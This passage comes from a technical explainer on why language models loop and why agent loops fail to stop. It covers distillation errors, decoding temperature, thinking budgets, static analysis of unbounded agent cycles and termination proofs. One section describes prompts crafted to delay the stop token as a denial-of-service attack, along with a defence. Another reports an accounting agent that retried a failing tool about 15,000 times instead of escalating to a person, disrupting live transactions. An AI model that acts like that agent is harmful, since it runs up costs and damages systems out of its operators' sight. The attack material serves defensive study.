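| QwQ-32B, the teacher | 4% |

The test is deliberately strict. If ten occurrences of a 10-token string were enough, 49% of QwQ-32B's responses would count as loops instead of 4%. Pipis and colleagues read responses that only the looser test flagged and found that the repetition in nearly all of them was harmless, such as working that reused the same formula. Greedy responses to the same problem are often identical, so these percentages depend on 60 problems rather than 1,200 independent runs.

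A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the student's extra looping to errors in learning. They also found more looping on harder problems. They ranked the problems by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones.

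Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it and then endlessly repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." Since they found more answers on easy problems, they had more chances to get stuck this way.

### A hard step beside an easy one

Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and restates something earlier with probability 0.3. The student can easily imitate the restating, but the right step depends on the details of the problem, and the student may be unable to tell it from several other plausible steps.

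Pipis and colleagues work out what training does to such a student. Suppose the student can't distinguish between n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own correct forward step. It then has to use the same probabilities in all of them, and the best fit to the teacher's choices is their average, which gives 0.3 to going back and 0.7/n to each of the n forward steps.

With five lookalikes, each forward step gets a probability of 0.14. The student still gives 70% of its probability to moving forward, but going back is the most probable single choice, so greedy decoding goes back every time. With greedy decoding, the teacher would move forward every time. Three lookalikes are enough to cause this, because each forward step then gets about 0.23, which is still less than the probability of going back.

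To test the idea, Pipis and colleagues trained a small transformer to find its way through a graph. A walk begins at a start node and moves to a junction with five paths, one of which leads to the goal. The training walks take the right path but jump back to the start with probability 0.3 at each step. Following a path is easy to learn, but choosing the right one at the junction is hard, because the network has to work out where each path ends before taking one.

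Under greedy decoding, many of the network's walks went back and forth between the start and the junction. Only 5.5% reached the goal, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. The loops almost disappeared with shorter paths, which make the right choice easier to learn.

### What temperature can and can't repair

The same numbers show why a higher temperature helps. Suppose that at every visit to the junction, the student gives one option a probability of 0.3 and each of the other five 0.14, regardless of what happened before. Temperature changes these probabilities as follows.

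| Temperature | Chance of going back at each visit | Average returns before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | about 410 |
| 0 | 100% | never moves on |

At any temperature above zero, this loop ends with probability one after a finite average number of returns. But the student is then equally likely to take any of the five paths, so it still takes a wrong one four times out of five.

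Pipis and colleagues also tested a version of the task whose training walks sometimes explore wrong paths. At a temperature of 1, the network's walks were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's, and 72% of them reached the goal within the token limit, while nearly all of the teacher's did. The real models showed the same pattern. Loops largely disappeared at high temperatures, but the OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer responses than their teacher, QwQ-32B.

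Some developers warn users against low temperatures for this reason. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 because lower settings may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical or reasoning tasks.

### Errors that come back

A model can also loop because it repeats a mistake, rather than because it avoids a hard step. In another AIME problem, the task is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B reduced the problem correctly, then made a mistake about the sum of the digits in the even positions. The mistake implied that the last digit was 0, which is impossible. The model restarted the analysis, made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction about five more times.

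Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the graph task by removing the hard choice. Each training walk now took one of the five paths at random and returned to the start if the path was wrong. A network that learned this perfectly would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained network came close, but it gave some paths slightly higher probabilities and tended to do so for the same paths on later visits. Greedy decoding turned this small bias into a loop, and only 44% of walks reached the goal.

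To check whether the network was simply copying its last choice, the researchers also recorded which path ranked second at each visit. Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked path, so the network had no earlier choice of it to copy, yet the same path ranked second on 60% of consecutive visits. The top-ranked path stayed the same on 80%.

Here, about 99% of sampled walks reached the goal at the positive temperatures tested, and at a temperature of 1 they were about as long as the teacher's. Raising the temperature is therefore a good remedy when the learned probabilities are almost right, but not when the right step has lost most of its probability.

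### Repetition feeds on itself

A loop also becomes harder to leave the longer it lasts. In both traced examples, the probability of the most likely next token rose toward 1 as the loop went on. A small share of looping examples in the training data can produce this effect. When Pipis and colleagues made one training walk in a thousand an endless loop between the start and the junction, the network's early choices barely changed, but once a walk began to loop, the probability of going back climbed toward 1.

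In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that the models' attention weights fall mostly on the first few tokens and the most recent ones. After a few repetitions, the recent text contains little except the loop, which makes another repetition more likely. They also found that before an exact loop begins, the output often makes the same point in many differently worded sentences, with frequent restarts such as "But" and "Wait".

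Temperature has a limited ability to break an established loop. If every token in the loop has a probability of 0.9999, plain sampling at a temperature of 1 takes 10,000 tokens on average to leave it. At a temperature of 0.5, the average would be about 100 million tokens if a single alternative held the remaining probability. Liquid AI, a company that makes small models, still saw significant looping at a temperature of 0.67, according to its *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026).

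Another quick remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. However, it can also cause the runaway output it is meant to prevent. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied a strong penalty of 1.30 to a small Gemma 4 model from Google that was writing a program. Code has to repeat the same commands, but the penalty made these less likely, so the model generated made-up commands instead. In 22 of 30 attempts, it ran to the maximum length with increasingly broken syntax. A penalty of 1.15 did not cause this problem in their tests.

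### Newer and larger models

Duan and colleagues built a set of 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, including long division, square roots to up to 500 digits, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. They distinguish loops of digits from loops of statements.

| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 45% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 14% | 36% |
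| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 14% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4% | 0.3% |

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The conflict over size is smaller than it seems, because larger models in both Qwen families produce fewer statement loops, the kind found in the AIME traces. In Qwen3, the total doesn't show this trend because digit loops become more common with size. Digit loops are also frequent in models with no reasoning training, so they probably have a different cause.

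Findings differ on whether distillation increases looping. A distilled model can learn imperfectly from its teacher, but it doesn't always loop more. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 looped on 15% of the tasks, about half the rate of Qwen's own reasoning model of that size.

Tests of Gemma 4 give clearer evidence that a larger size doesn't prevent looping. Lazaridis and colleagues asked four Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as every episode of a television series or all 88 constellations, at a temperature of 0.7. With thinking on, the largest model, with 31 billion parameters, looped in 13 of 64 runs, while each of the other three looped in six. With thinking off, the smallest model listed about 47 constellations mostly correctly, then filled places 48 to 88 with "Volans". The researchers chose prompts that cause trouble, so these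 rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

With limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger models often failed by repeatedly proposing an episode title, rejecting it and starting again with another. They used new words each time, so a test for repeated text can miss this failure. Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the models lacked the fact they needed, in which case no change to the decoding rule could supply it.

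Commercial services have also had problems with looping. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports that 3% to 5% of requests looped until they reached the output limit, whether it was 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. The user was sending more than a hundred prompts at once, and the figure comes from one application.

### Training against loops

Pipis and colleagues propose two changes to the text that student models learn from. Developers could add short hints where a student predicts the teacher's text badly, to make the right step easier to learn. Training texts could also favour approaches that the model hasn't yet tried. In the graph task with equally likely paths, the researchers subtracted 0.1 from the probability of each path already visited. The trained network then never revisited a path under greedy decoding and always reached the goal. They haven't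 tested either proposal on a real reasoning model.

Liquid AI trained directly against loops when it made a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, from January 2026, gives the share of looping responses after each stage of training:

| Stage | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| Mid-training, which included reasoning texts | 15.74% |
| Imitation of further reasoning texts | 14.98% |
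| Preference training, with looping responses as bad examples | 4.32% |
| Reinforcement learning, with an early penalty for repetition | 0.36% |

Imitation barely helped, which fits the view that copying good reasoning leaves the harmful errors in place. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on its own outputs, may need an explicit penalty to reduce looping. Pipis and colleagues found that a Phi-4 reasoning model looped about as often after a light round of reinforcement learning (45%) as without it (43%).

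Liquid AI's later method finds the first token of the first repeat in a looping response and collects up to 20 plausible alternatives for that position. It then trains the model to prefer those alternatives there, while keeping the model's other probabilities nearly fixed. The company reports that looping fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5-4B under greedy decoding. After this training, both models scored better at low temperatures than near 1. Some of the apparent benefit of high temperatures for reasoning may therefore come only from avoiding loops.

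A response without a loop may still fail to end. Lazaridis and colleagues also applied the procedure to Qwen3.5-4B and tested it on 400 new prompts. The original model repeated itself in 181 responses, and the retrained model in none. But the retrained model ran to the token limit on 113 of those 181 prompts. Across all 400 prompts, the number of responses that ended on their own rose from 95 to 189, still less than half. Some of the others might have finished with a higher limit.

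The method also depends on stopping the training early. After a full pass through the training data, loops came back in about 6% of responses and scores on most other tests fell sharply. On one Gemma 4 model, the method resolved four loops but introduced four new ones.

### Thinking budgets

Software can also limit the chain of thought directly. Reasoning models mark the end of their thinking with a special token. When a thinking budget runs out, the software inserts this token, and the model then writes its answer.

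According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter thinking versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 never finished their reasoning on a noticeable share of test questions. Without a limit, their benchmark scores were near zero, so the testers set a budget of 32,000 tokens for every thinking model. Larger models in the same families stopped far more reliably. The report suggests, only as a suspicion, that the smallest ones had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs.

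A budget that is too small also cuts off good reasoning. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) defines the truncation rate as the share of outputs cut off at a budget of b tokens. This rate is the survival probability S(b), and it directly affects accuracy. With a limit of 128 tokens for thinking and answer together, almost no truncated response contained an answer. At 512 tokens, software that extracted partial answers got 31.8% of the truncated responses right.

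Raising the budget helps only runs that were going to finish. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes the failure in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as bimodal, meaning that runs fall into two separate groups, and in the failing group a loop uses up the entire budget. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) compares fixed budgets with methods that decide during a run when to stop thinking. Across six models, unnecessary thinking varied considerably between samples, so any fixed budget will be too large for some runs and too small for others.

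Duan and colleagues tried to predict statement loops from a model's internal state. Their monitor scores each sentence by how closely it resembles looping text and raises an alarm when high scores accumulate. Across eight models, it caught between 64% and 76% of loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the text began to repeat. It also raised an alarm on 24% to 34% of the runs that didn't loop, which is too many for a system that ends a run at every alarm.

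Closing the thinking phase with the &lt;/think&gt; token doesn't ensure that the answer ends. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) documents models that kept reasoning in the answer, sometimes repeating "Wait, let me continue", until they reached the overall limit. Most of these responses counted as wrong because they never gave a final answer in the required form. A thinking budget therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the answer or on the total output.

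### Inputs that delay the stop token

The loops described so far arise by accident, but people can also write inputs that make the stop token less likely, so that a model produces far more text than the request needs. This wastes the provider's computing time and can slow the service for other users, which makes it a denial-of-service attack.

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Manu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect with an over-generation factor, the number of tokens produced divided by the size of the model's context window. In tests on Microsoft's Phi-3 model, the more effective of two automated attacks reached an average factor of 2.7, and 46% of its outputs reached the token budget without stopping. The factor is poorly suited to comparing models with very different windows, because it depends on window size as well as output length. An output of 8,000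 tokens has a factor of 2 if the window holds 4,000 tokens and about 0.06 if it holds 128,000.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, describe a defence that acts on the stop token. The server keeps a reputation score for each user, which falls when the user's requests resemble attacks in their length, running time and use of the hardware. The score sets a length bound for the user's outputs:

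length bound = minimum + (current score / initial score) × (maximum − minimum)

A user's bound ranges from twice the average output length to the system's overall limit. If these are 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, a user whose score has fallen by half gets a bound of 4,500 tokens. Once an output passes its bound, the software adjusts the stop token's score to make an ending more likely. The adjustment depends on how often any one token has recurred since the bound and how far the stop token's score has typically been below the top-ranked token's. The output can still continue past its bound, so only the system's overall limit is a hard bound.

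Zhang and colleagues simulated attacks on six models. Adding the stop-token adjustment cut the total time to process all requests by about 50% on average, and by 60% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They also compared the whole defence, which includes a new way of ordering requests, with a first-come, first-served queue when there was no attack. With the defence, total time ranged from 20% less to 5% more for five of the models, but was 67% more for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Zhang and colleagues still describe normal performance as comparable.

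## How agent loops fail to stop

An agent loop may keep making model calls even when a token limit ends each one, because in many agents the decision to continue depends on something the programmer doesn't control. Such a loop can run for days even if no call takes more than a few seconds.

### What decides whether to continue

The agent that repaired auth.ts stopped because its fourth output contained no tool call. Whether other agents stop depends on a tool's result. An agent told to keep editing until the tests pass will never stop if the tests can't pass, for instance because the test machine lacks a library. Errors can also keep a loop going. Many programs respond to a malformed output or a failed tool call by trying again, and the next attempt fails too if the cause remains.

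Retrying works well for temporary faults. If a web service fails 30% of the time at random, a program that retries until it succeeds needs 1.4 attempts on average, and fewer than one run in 100,000 needs more than ten. If the fault is permanent, every attempt fails and the loop never ends. If one task in a hundred contains a permanent fault, a developer who tries the agent on 20 tasks has an 82% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

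When the model's output alone decides whether an agent loop ends, the softmax gives a weak guarantee that it will. The argument that gives a transformer's stop token a minimum probability applies to every other token too. Under plain sampling, any particular short closing message therefore has some minimum probability after every history, so the loop ends with probability one. But if the minimum for each token were one in a billion and the shortest closing message took two tokens, the guaranteed chance of ending would be only 10⁻¹⁸ per turn. Greedy decoding can remove this guarantee, and so can a mask that forces every output to be a tool call. A loop that repeats until a remote server answers has no such guarantee, because no model output can make a dead server respond.

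### A loop inside a model wrapper

Hou and colleagues use the term "infinite agentic loop" for a path through an agent's program that can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents with no effective limit. The term applies even if no run has ever gone on forever.

Their main example comes from Bisheng, an open-source project. It contains a wrapper, a piece of code that lets the rest of the program call different companies' models in the same way. For models from the company Moonshot, the wrapper does the following:

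1. It sends the message history to the model.
2. It reads the label that says why the output ended.
3. If the output requests a web search, it appends the model's message and a tool message to the history.
4. If the label says that the output ended with tool calls, it goes back to step 1. Otherwise, it returns the result.

This code doesn't count passes or measure elapsed time. If the model requests a search on every pass, the wrapper keeps calling the model, each time with a longer history and at a higher price.

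The code also mishandles a first tool request that is not a web search. A "break" command skips the remaining requests, but Hou and colleagues point out that it exits only the inner loop over those requests, while the outer loop continues. The wrapper has added nothing to the history, so it sends the model exactly the same text again. Under greedy choice, the model would make the same request forever.

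The rest of the program treats the wrapper as a single model call. Suppose an agent uses it in a loop with a limit of 20 turns. The turn counter goes up only when the wrapper returns, so the agent could stay in its first turn forever.

### Checking whether a limit covers the whole cycle

Searching a program for loops isn't enough to find such faults, because most loops are harmless and many agent cycles contain no loop command. In LangGraph, a framework for building agents, a developer declares the steps of a workflow and the connections between them. Connections that lead back to an earlier step create a cycle. In AutoGen, another framework, agents can reply to one another in a group chat that the framework runs.

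Hou and colleagues built an analyser, IAL-Scan, that examines an agent's code without running it. It works in five steps:

1. It translates the code into a common description of the model and tool calls, the data that grow, the conditions for repeating and the limits. This includes connections that a framework makes behind the scenes, such as the one between a registered tool and the code that later calls it.
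2. It draws these elements as a graph and finds every group whose members can all lead to one another, just as the grammar algorithms group symbols. Each group is a possible cycle. The analyser ignores exits at this stage, because it is looking for what can repeat.
3. It keeps a cycle only if the agent can reach it and it contains an agent's action, a costly call or growing data. It drops familiar harmless cycles, such as reading search results page by page.
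4. It identifies what controls the repetition: a fixed rule, the model's output, a tool's result, the state of an outside system, an error, or a mixture.
5. It checks whether an effective limit covers the cycle.

A limit covers a cycle if it restricts how often the whole cycle can repeat. Suppose one agent writes a draft, a second agent evaluates it, and the program sends rejected drafts back. Limiting the writer to ten turns per draft ensures that each draft ends, but it doesn't limit the number of drafts. In the Bisheng case, limiting the surrounding agent's turns would also fail, because the endless cycle occurs within a single turn. A program can therefore contain a working limit and still have no bound on its running time.

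The analyser records that the Bisheng wrapper can leave its loop when the output contains no tool call, but it still counts the loop as uncovered because that exit depends on what the model outputs.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, then reviews the remaining candidate cycles using the relevant code extracts. It can only reject a candidate, for example because the code is a test or has a fixed limit, and the extracts must support its reason.

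### What the repositories contained

Hou and colleagues ran the analyser on 6,549 public repositories of agent applications, containing 33 million lines of Python. The first five steps left 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model's filter reduced these to 74 findings. Two of the researchers independently read the code for each finding. They agreed on 94.6% and settled the rest by discussion. They confirmed 68 findings in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%.

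| Pattern | Confirmed cases | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Chats among several agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback from runners, delegation or evaluators | 5 | 4 |

LiteRAG, one of the projects, can retry forever. Its planner requests a plan from a model until it gets one that it can read and accept. The program silently ignores reading errors and resets the success marker when it rejects a plan, so either failure leads back to the same model call.

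A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA has a similar fault. When the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again. The message may well help on the next attempt, but the code doesn't limit how many times it retries.

The root cause in all 68 cases was the lack of a strong bound on the repeated path, almost by definition, since the reviewers confirmed only cases without one. The contributing causes are more informative, though they overlap. Tool results or failures drove retries in 28 cases, the model's output controlled the loop's ending in 26, and 23 lacked an exit.

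LangGraph and AutoGen account for 45 of the 68 cases. Their share may only reflect how many projects use them, so it doesn't show that they are riskier than other frameworks, but it helps explain why the analyser needs a model of each framework's behaviour. When Hou and colleagues removed that model, the number of findings rose from 74 to 276, while the number of real failures among them fell from 68 to 61. Removing the coverage check instead reduced the real failures to 60 but only raised false alarms from six to ten. The filter probably made up for some of the missing check, because it also looks for fixed limits.

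OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent, did worse than the analyser. With the same underlying model and three minutes per project, it found 50 of the 68 failures in the 264 projects that had candidates. It ran out of time or hit an error in 75 of those projects, and it used about 142,000 tokens per project, compared with the analyser's 4,200. The comparison favours the analyser, because the 68 failures came from the analyser's own findings.

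### Why this is not a failure rate

The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the repositories, but the share of all agents that can run forever may be different, because the study covers only Python programs on GitHub that use one of eight frameworks and have at least one star. Private company systems may be better or worse.

The count also leaves out many ways an agent loop can fail to stop. Hou and colleagues excluded loops that can be recognized only from the meaning of the work, such as an agent that keeps rewording the same failed search. They treated a loop as covered if it had a framework's default limit or a configurable one, even though an operator might set the configurable limit far too high. The first steps found no candidates in the other 6,285 projects, so the total omits any failures those steps overlooked there.

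Reviewers found the study's confirmed cases by reading code, without needing to observe an endless run. In practice, a provider's spending limit or a server's timeout might end the loop, and the fault that starts it might almost never occur. The study is still good evidence that real projects contain uncovered cycles, and it gives developers a useful list of places to look.

### Checking configuration files

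Developers often describe an agent in a configuration file, which names the model, the tools and perhaps a maximum number of steps. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) treats these files as programs in a typed lambda calculus, a small mathematical language whose programs are made of functions. The types specify what each function accepts and returns, so a checker can determine whether the functions fit together.

In this language, an agent loop with a limit of 20 steps is a function that can call itself. Each call lowers the limit by one, and at zero the function returns its input unchanged. Liu proves by induction that a loop with limit n ends after at most n passes, even if the model never signals that it has finished. The proof assistant Coq checked the result.

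The proof assumes that every model call and tool call ends. The Bisheng wrapper violates this assumption because what looks like one call contains a loop without a limit. The proof also assumes that each pass leads to at most one further pass, so it doesn't cover an agent that starts several copies of itself.

Liu also derives a cost limit of n times the cost of the most expensive call. In the paper's example, 20 steps at $0.01 per call cost at most $0.20. The total can be higher because a pass can include a paid tool call as well as a model call, and because model calls cost more as the history grows. If every turn adds as much text as the first call contained, the twentieth call costs $0.20 and all 20 together cost $2.10.

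The practical product is a linter, a tool that looks for likely mistakes in a file without running it. Four of its rules concern how a run proceeds or ends:

| Rule | What it flags |
|---|---|
| L003 | A step limit of zero, so the loop does no work |
| L004 | No "terminate" tool for the model to call when it has finished |
| L013 | A router, which sends requests to different agents, with no default route |
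| L017 | No step limit in the file |

Only L017 checks for the kind of fault that Hou and colleagues studied. For termination, a missing step limit is a more serious fault than a missing terminate tool. With a limit of 20 steps and no terminate tool, the agent uses all 20 steps and the program then cuts it off, which wastes money but still ends the run. Yet in the paper's sample output, the linter classes a missing terminate tool as an error, before adjusting for the framework, and a missing step limit only as a warning.

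L004 also assumes that an agent finishes by calling a special tool, but the agent that repaired auth.ts finished by writing a message without a tool call.

Liu ran the linter on 835 configuration files from 17 repositories and found 94.1% of them "structurally incomplete". Liu estimates that only 54% of the linter's warnings were correct when it read just the configuration files, because the part that seemed to be missing was often in the accompanying Python code. The 94.1% is therefore not the share of agents that may run forever. When the linter read both the configuration files and the code, the estimated share of correct warnings rose to between 96% and 100% on samples of 50 and 175.

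One of the files describes a research analyst agent in the CrewAI framework that has no tools. The linter reported a missing terminate tool, which it downgraded to a note because CrewAI handles termination in Python, and warned that the file had no step limit. But Liu translates this file into a single model call, so it contains no loop to limit. If CrewAI runs a loop around that call, the loop and any limit on it are in the Python code.

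The linter checks for missing settings, whereas the analyser first finds a cycle in the code and then checks whether anything limits it. This difference explains how one study can flag 94% of files and the other 0.7% of projects. A linter is quick and can catch an omission before anyone writes the rest of the program. But a clean result is weak evidence that the program will stop, because a file may set a limit of 20 steps while the code contains another loop that the limit doesn't cover.

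### How agents lost the limit of a full context window

Many agent runs used to end only because they filled the context window, before developers began to work around that limit. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, the history starts at 10,000 and every turn adds at least 2,000. The remaining room then falls by at least 2,000 tokens per turn and can't go below zero, so the run ends after at most 95 turns. A quantity with these properties is called a ranking function, and it is the standard tool for proving that a loop ends.

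A run that hit this limit usually stopped with an error, perhaps in the middle of an edit. But the limit was a hard bound, and it held even if the developer had never thought about termination.

Claude Code and Codex summarise the history, which removes the bound on the number of turns. Suppose the program replaces the history with a summary whenever the history reaches 180,000 tokens, and the new history, including the instructions, takes up 20,000. The first summary comes after 85 turns. The room left in the context window then jumps from 20,000 tokens to 180,000, and another 80 turns pass before the next summary. This cycle can repeat forever, and the program sends the model about 8 million tokens each time. The remaining room still falls within each cycle, but it rises at each summary, so it is no longer a ranking function for the whole run.

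Summaries can also hide that a run is repeating itself. If a summary omits a failed approach, the model may try it again, fail again and lose the record of that failure at the next summary. A longer memory of failed attempts would make this less likely but wouldn't restore the bound.

Some programs repeatedly restart the agent with an empty history. They give it the same instructions each time and keep its progress in files, so a new session can continue the work without carrying the old history. A session may end when it reaches its own limit or fills its context window, but the program then starts another. Unless the program itself has a limit or a reliable test of whether the work is finished, it can keep starting sessions after there is nothing left to do.

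A loop can also avoid filling the context window without any summary or restart if its history doesn't grow. In the Bisheng wrapper, repeated web searches would eventually fill the window, but repeated requests for another tool would send the same text each time and never fill it. Hou and colleagues list possible exhaustion of the context window as a consequence in only 19 of their 68 cases, so developers can't count on a full window to end the run in the other 49.

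### The accounting agent

A 2026 incident shows how fast costs can rise when an agent fails to stop. A runaway agent ran up a $50,000 cloud bill, according to Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*. Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, says the incident appears in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's security firm Mandiant. The details that follow come from Churchill, who runs a company that operates its own agents.

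A global financial services provider used an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounting ledger. The agent came across a corrupted null value (an entry that marks missing data), and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or passing it to a person. It reportedly made more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. The agent could read and write to the company's billing databases, and the loop disrupted live transactions.

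The figures work out to more than four calls a second, at about $3.30 each. That is fast for a loop that waits for a large model to reply to each call, so the agent probably ran several calls at once or sent many of them to services faster than a language model. Either way, the bill grew by about $14 a second, leaving a person very little time to notice and intervene.

Churchill reports that no attacker was involved. The tool couldn't handle the bad value, so retrying was unlikely to work. A permanent fault like this makes a retry loop endless, and it can occur in just one record among thousands that the agent handles correctly.

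Someone could also plant such a fault on purpose. Hou and colleagues assume an attacker who can't change an agent's code but can send it ordinary requests and documents, which may be enough to cause repeated errors or tool calls. An attacker who got a malformed record into a ledger might run up the same kind of bill.

Churchill argues that the program should have checked limits on the agent's spending and call rate before every paid action. At the reported averages, a limit of 200 calls would have stopped the agent in under a minute, at a cost of about $670. It would not have reversed any changes the agent had already made to the billing databases.

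## How many steps an agent loop needs when progress is uncertain

Suppose an agent starts with 10 failing tests, and every round of edits fixes at least one and breaks none. The number of failing tests is then a ranking function. It can't go below zero and it falls by at least one per round, so the run ends within 10 rounds.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests on the same code. In 23% to 43% of the runs, depending on the model, the agent broke a previously passing test while handling a later request. Because the number of failing tests can rise, it is not a ranking function, but it can still indicate how long a run will take if it falls on average.

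### A measure that falls on average

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (Kötzing, 2024) gives the example of a lottery winner who has $1 million and spends $10,000 a day on average. The money lasts 100 days on average, even if the winner gains money at a casino on some days, and even if one day's luck affects the next day's bets.

Kenyon-Roberts and Ong (2021), in *Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus*, state the general rule. Let X(t) be a measure of the work remaining after t steps, and let ε be a fixed number above zero. Suppose that:

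- X(t) is never negative, and
- while the run continues, each step lowers X by at least ε on average, whatever has happened so far.

The run then ends with probability one and takes at most X(0)/ε steps on average. A measure with these properties is a ranking supermartingale. (A supermartingale is a random quantity that never rises on average.)

The proof uses the survival probability S(t) and follows an elementary argument in Lengler (2017), *Drift Analysis*:

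1. Average X over all runs, leaving it unchanged in runs that have ended. A share S(t) of the runs take another step, which lowers X by at least ε on average. The overall average therefore falls by at least ε × S(t).
2. Over the first n steps, it falls by at least ε × (S(0) + S(1) + … + S(n − 1)).
3. The average starts at X(0) and can't go below zero, so the total fall is at most X(0). The sum of survival probabilities is therefore at most X(0)/ε, however large n is.
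4. As n grows, this sum approaches the average length of a run.

According to Lengler, mathematicians have proved and rediscovered this result many times under different names.

The rule fails if the measure can go negative. Kötzing describes a process that starts at 1 and stops once it reaches zero or less. At each step it drops to −99 with probability 1/100 and otherwise stays where it is. It falls by 1 per step on average, so the formula predicts a single step, but the true average is 100. The average fall is misleading because it counts the full drop of 100, even though a drop of 1 would be enough to stop the process.

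### Ten failing tests

Now suppose that in each round the agent fixes one test with probability 0.6 and breaks one with probability 0.4. The number of failing tests falls by 0.2 per round on average, so a run that starts with 10 failing tests takes at most 10/0.2 = 50 rounds on average. In this case the average is exactly 50, because the expected fall is 0.2 in every round and the count can't jump past zero.

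If the agent is equally likely to fix a test or break one, the number of failing tests falls by zero on average, so the rule doesn't apply. That number changes in the same way as the number of unfinished symbols in the one-symbol grammar at p = 0.5, where each symbol either disappears or becomes two. The run therefore ends with probability one, but its average length is infinite. Kenyon-Roberts and Ong point out that such a walk can't have a ranking supermartingale, since that would make its average length finite.

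With the first probabilities reversed, the agent fixes a test with probability 0.4 and breaks one with probability 0.6. This matches the grammar at p = 0.6, so the chance that the count ever falls by one is 2/3. The agent finishes only if the count falls by one ten times, which has probability (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%.

| Fixes / breaks a test | Chance of ever finishing | Average rounds | Still running after 100 | After 10,000 |
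|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 1 | 50 | 8% | practically none |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | infinite | 68% | 8% |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.017 | infinite | 98% | 98% |

These figures assume that there is always another test to break. A project with 50 tests can have at most 50 failures, so in all three cases the run ends with probability one after a finite average number of rounds. That average stays at about 50 in the first case but becomes 910 in the second and about 9.4 billion in the third.

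Changing the loop helps much more. The program can run every test after each round and undo any edit that breaks one, so the number of failing tests never rises. An agent that fixes a test with probability 0.4 in each round then needs an average of 10/0.4, or 25, rounds to fix 10 failing tests.

### Four stages with a verifier

Some loops have to pass several checks in order. Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, study a language model paired with a verifier, a program that proves whether code meets a specification. The work has four stages:

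1. The model writes the code.
2. The code compiles.
3. The system finds invariants, which are facts that hold on every pass through a loop in the code.
4. A solver proves that the code is correct.

Each attempt passes the current stage with probability δ. If it fails, the system tries the same stage again.

This process is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. The chain is absorbing because every state can lead to "verified", which it never leaves. The number of stages left starts at 4 and falls by δ per attempt on average, so the process takes 4/δ attempts on average. Dantas and colleagues get the same result by adding four average waiting times of 1/δ each.

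With δ = 0.5, a run needs 4/δ = 8 attempts on average, but 36% of runs need more than 8 and about 1% need more than 16. Dantas and colleagues are therefore wrong to call 4/δ "a hard limit on computational costs".

A matrix formula covers chains with a less regular order. If Q contains the probabilities of moving between unfinished states, the average number of steps to finish from each state is given by (I − Q)⁻¹ times a column of ones. The same kind of inverse gives the probability that a language model with finitely many states terminates.

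The number of attempts depends heavily on where the system restarts after a failure. If a failed proof shows that the code is wrong, the system may have to go back to the first stage. If every failure sent it back there, the system would need four successes in a row, which takes 30 attempts on average at δ = 0.5.

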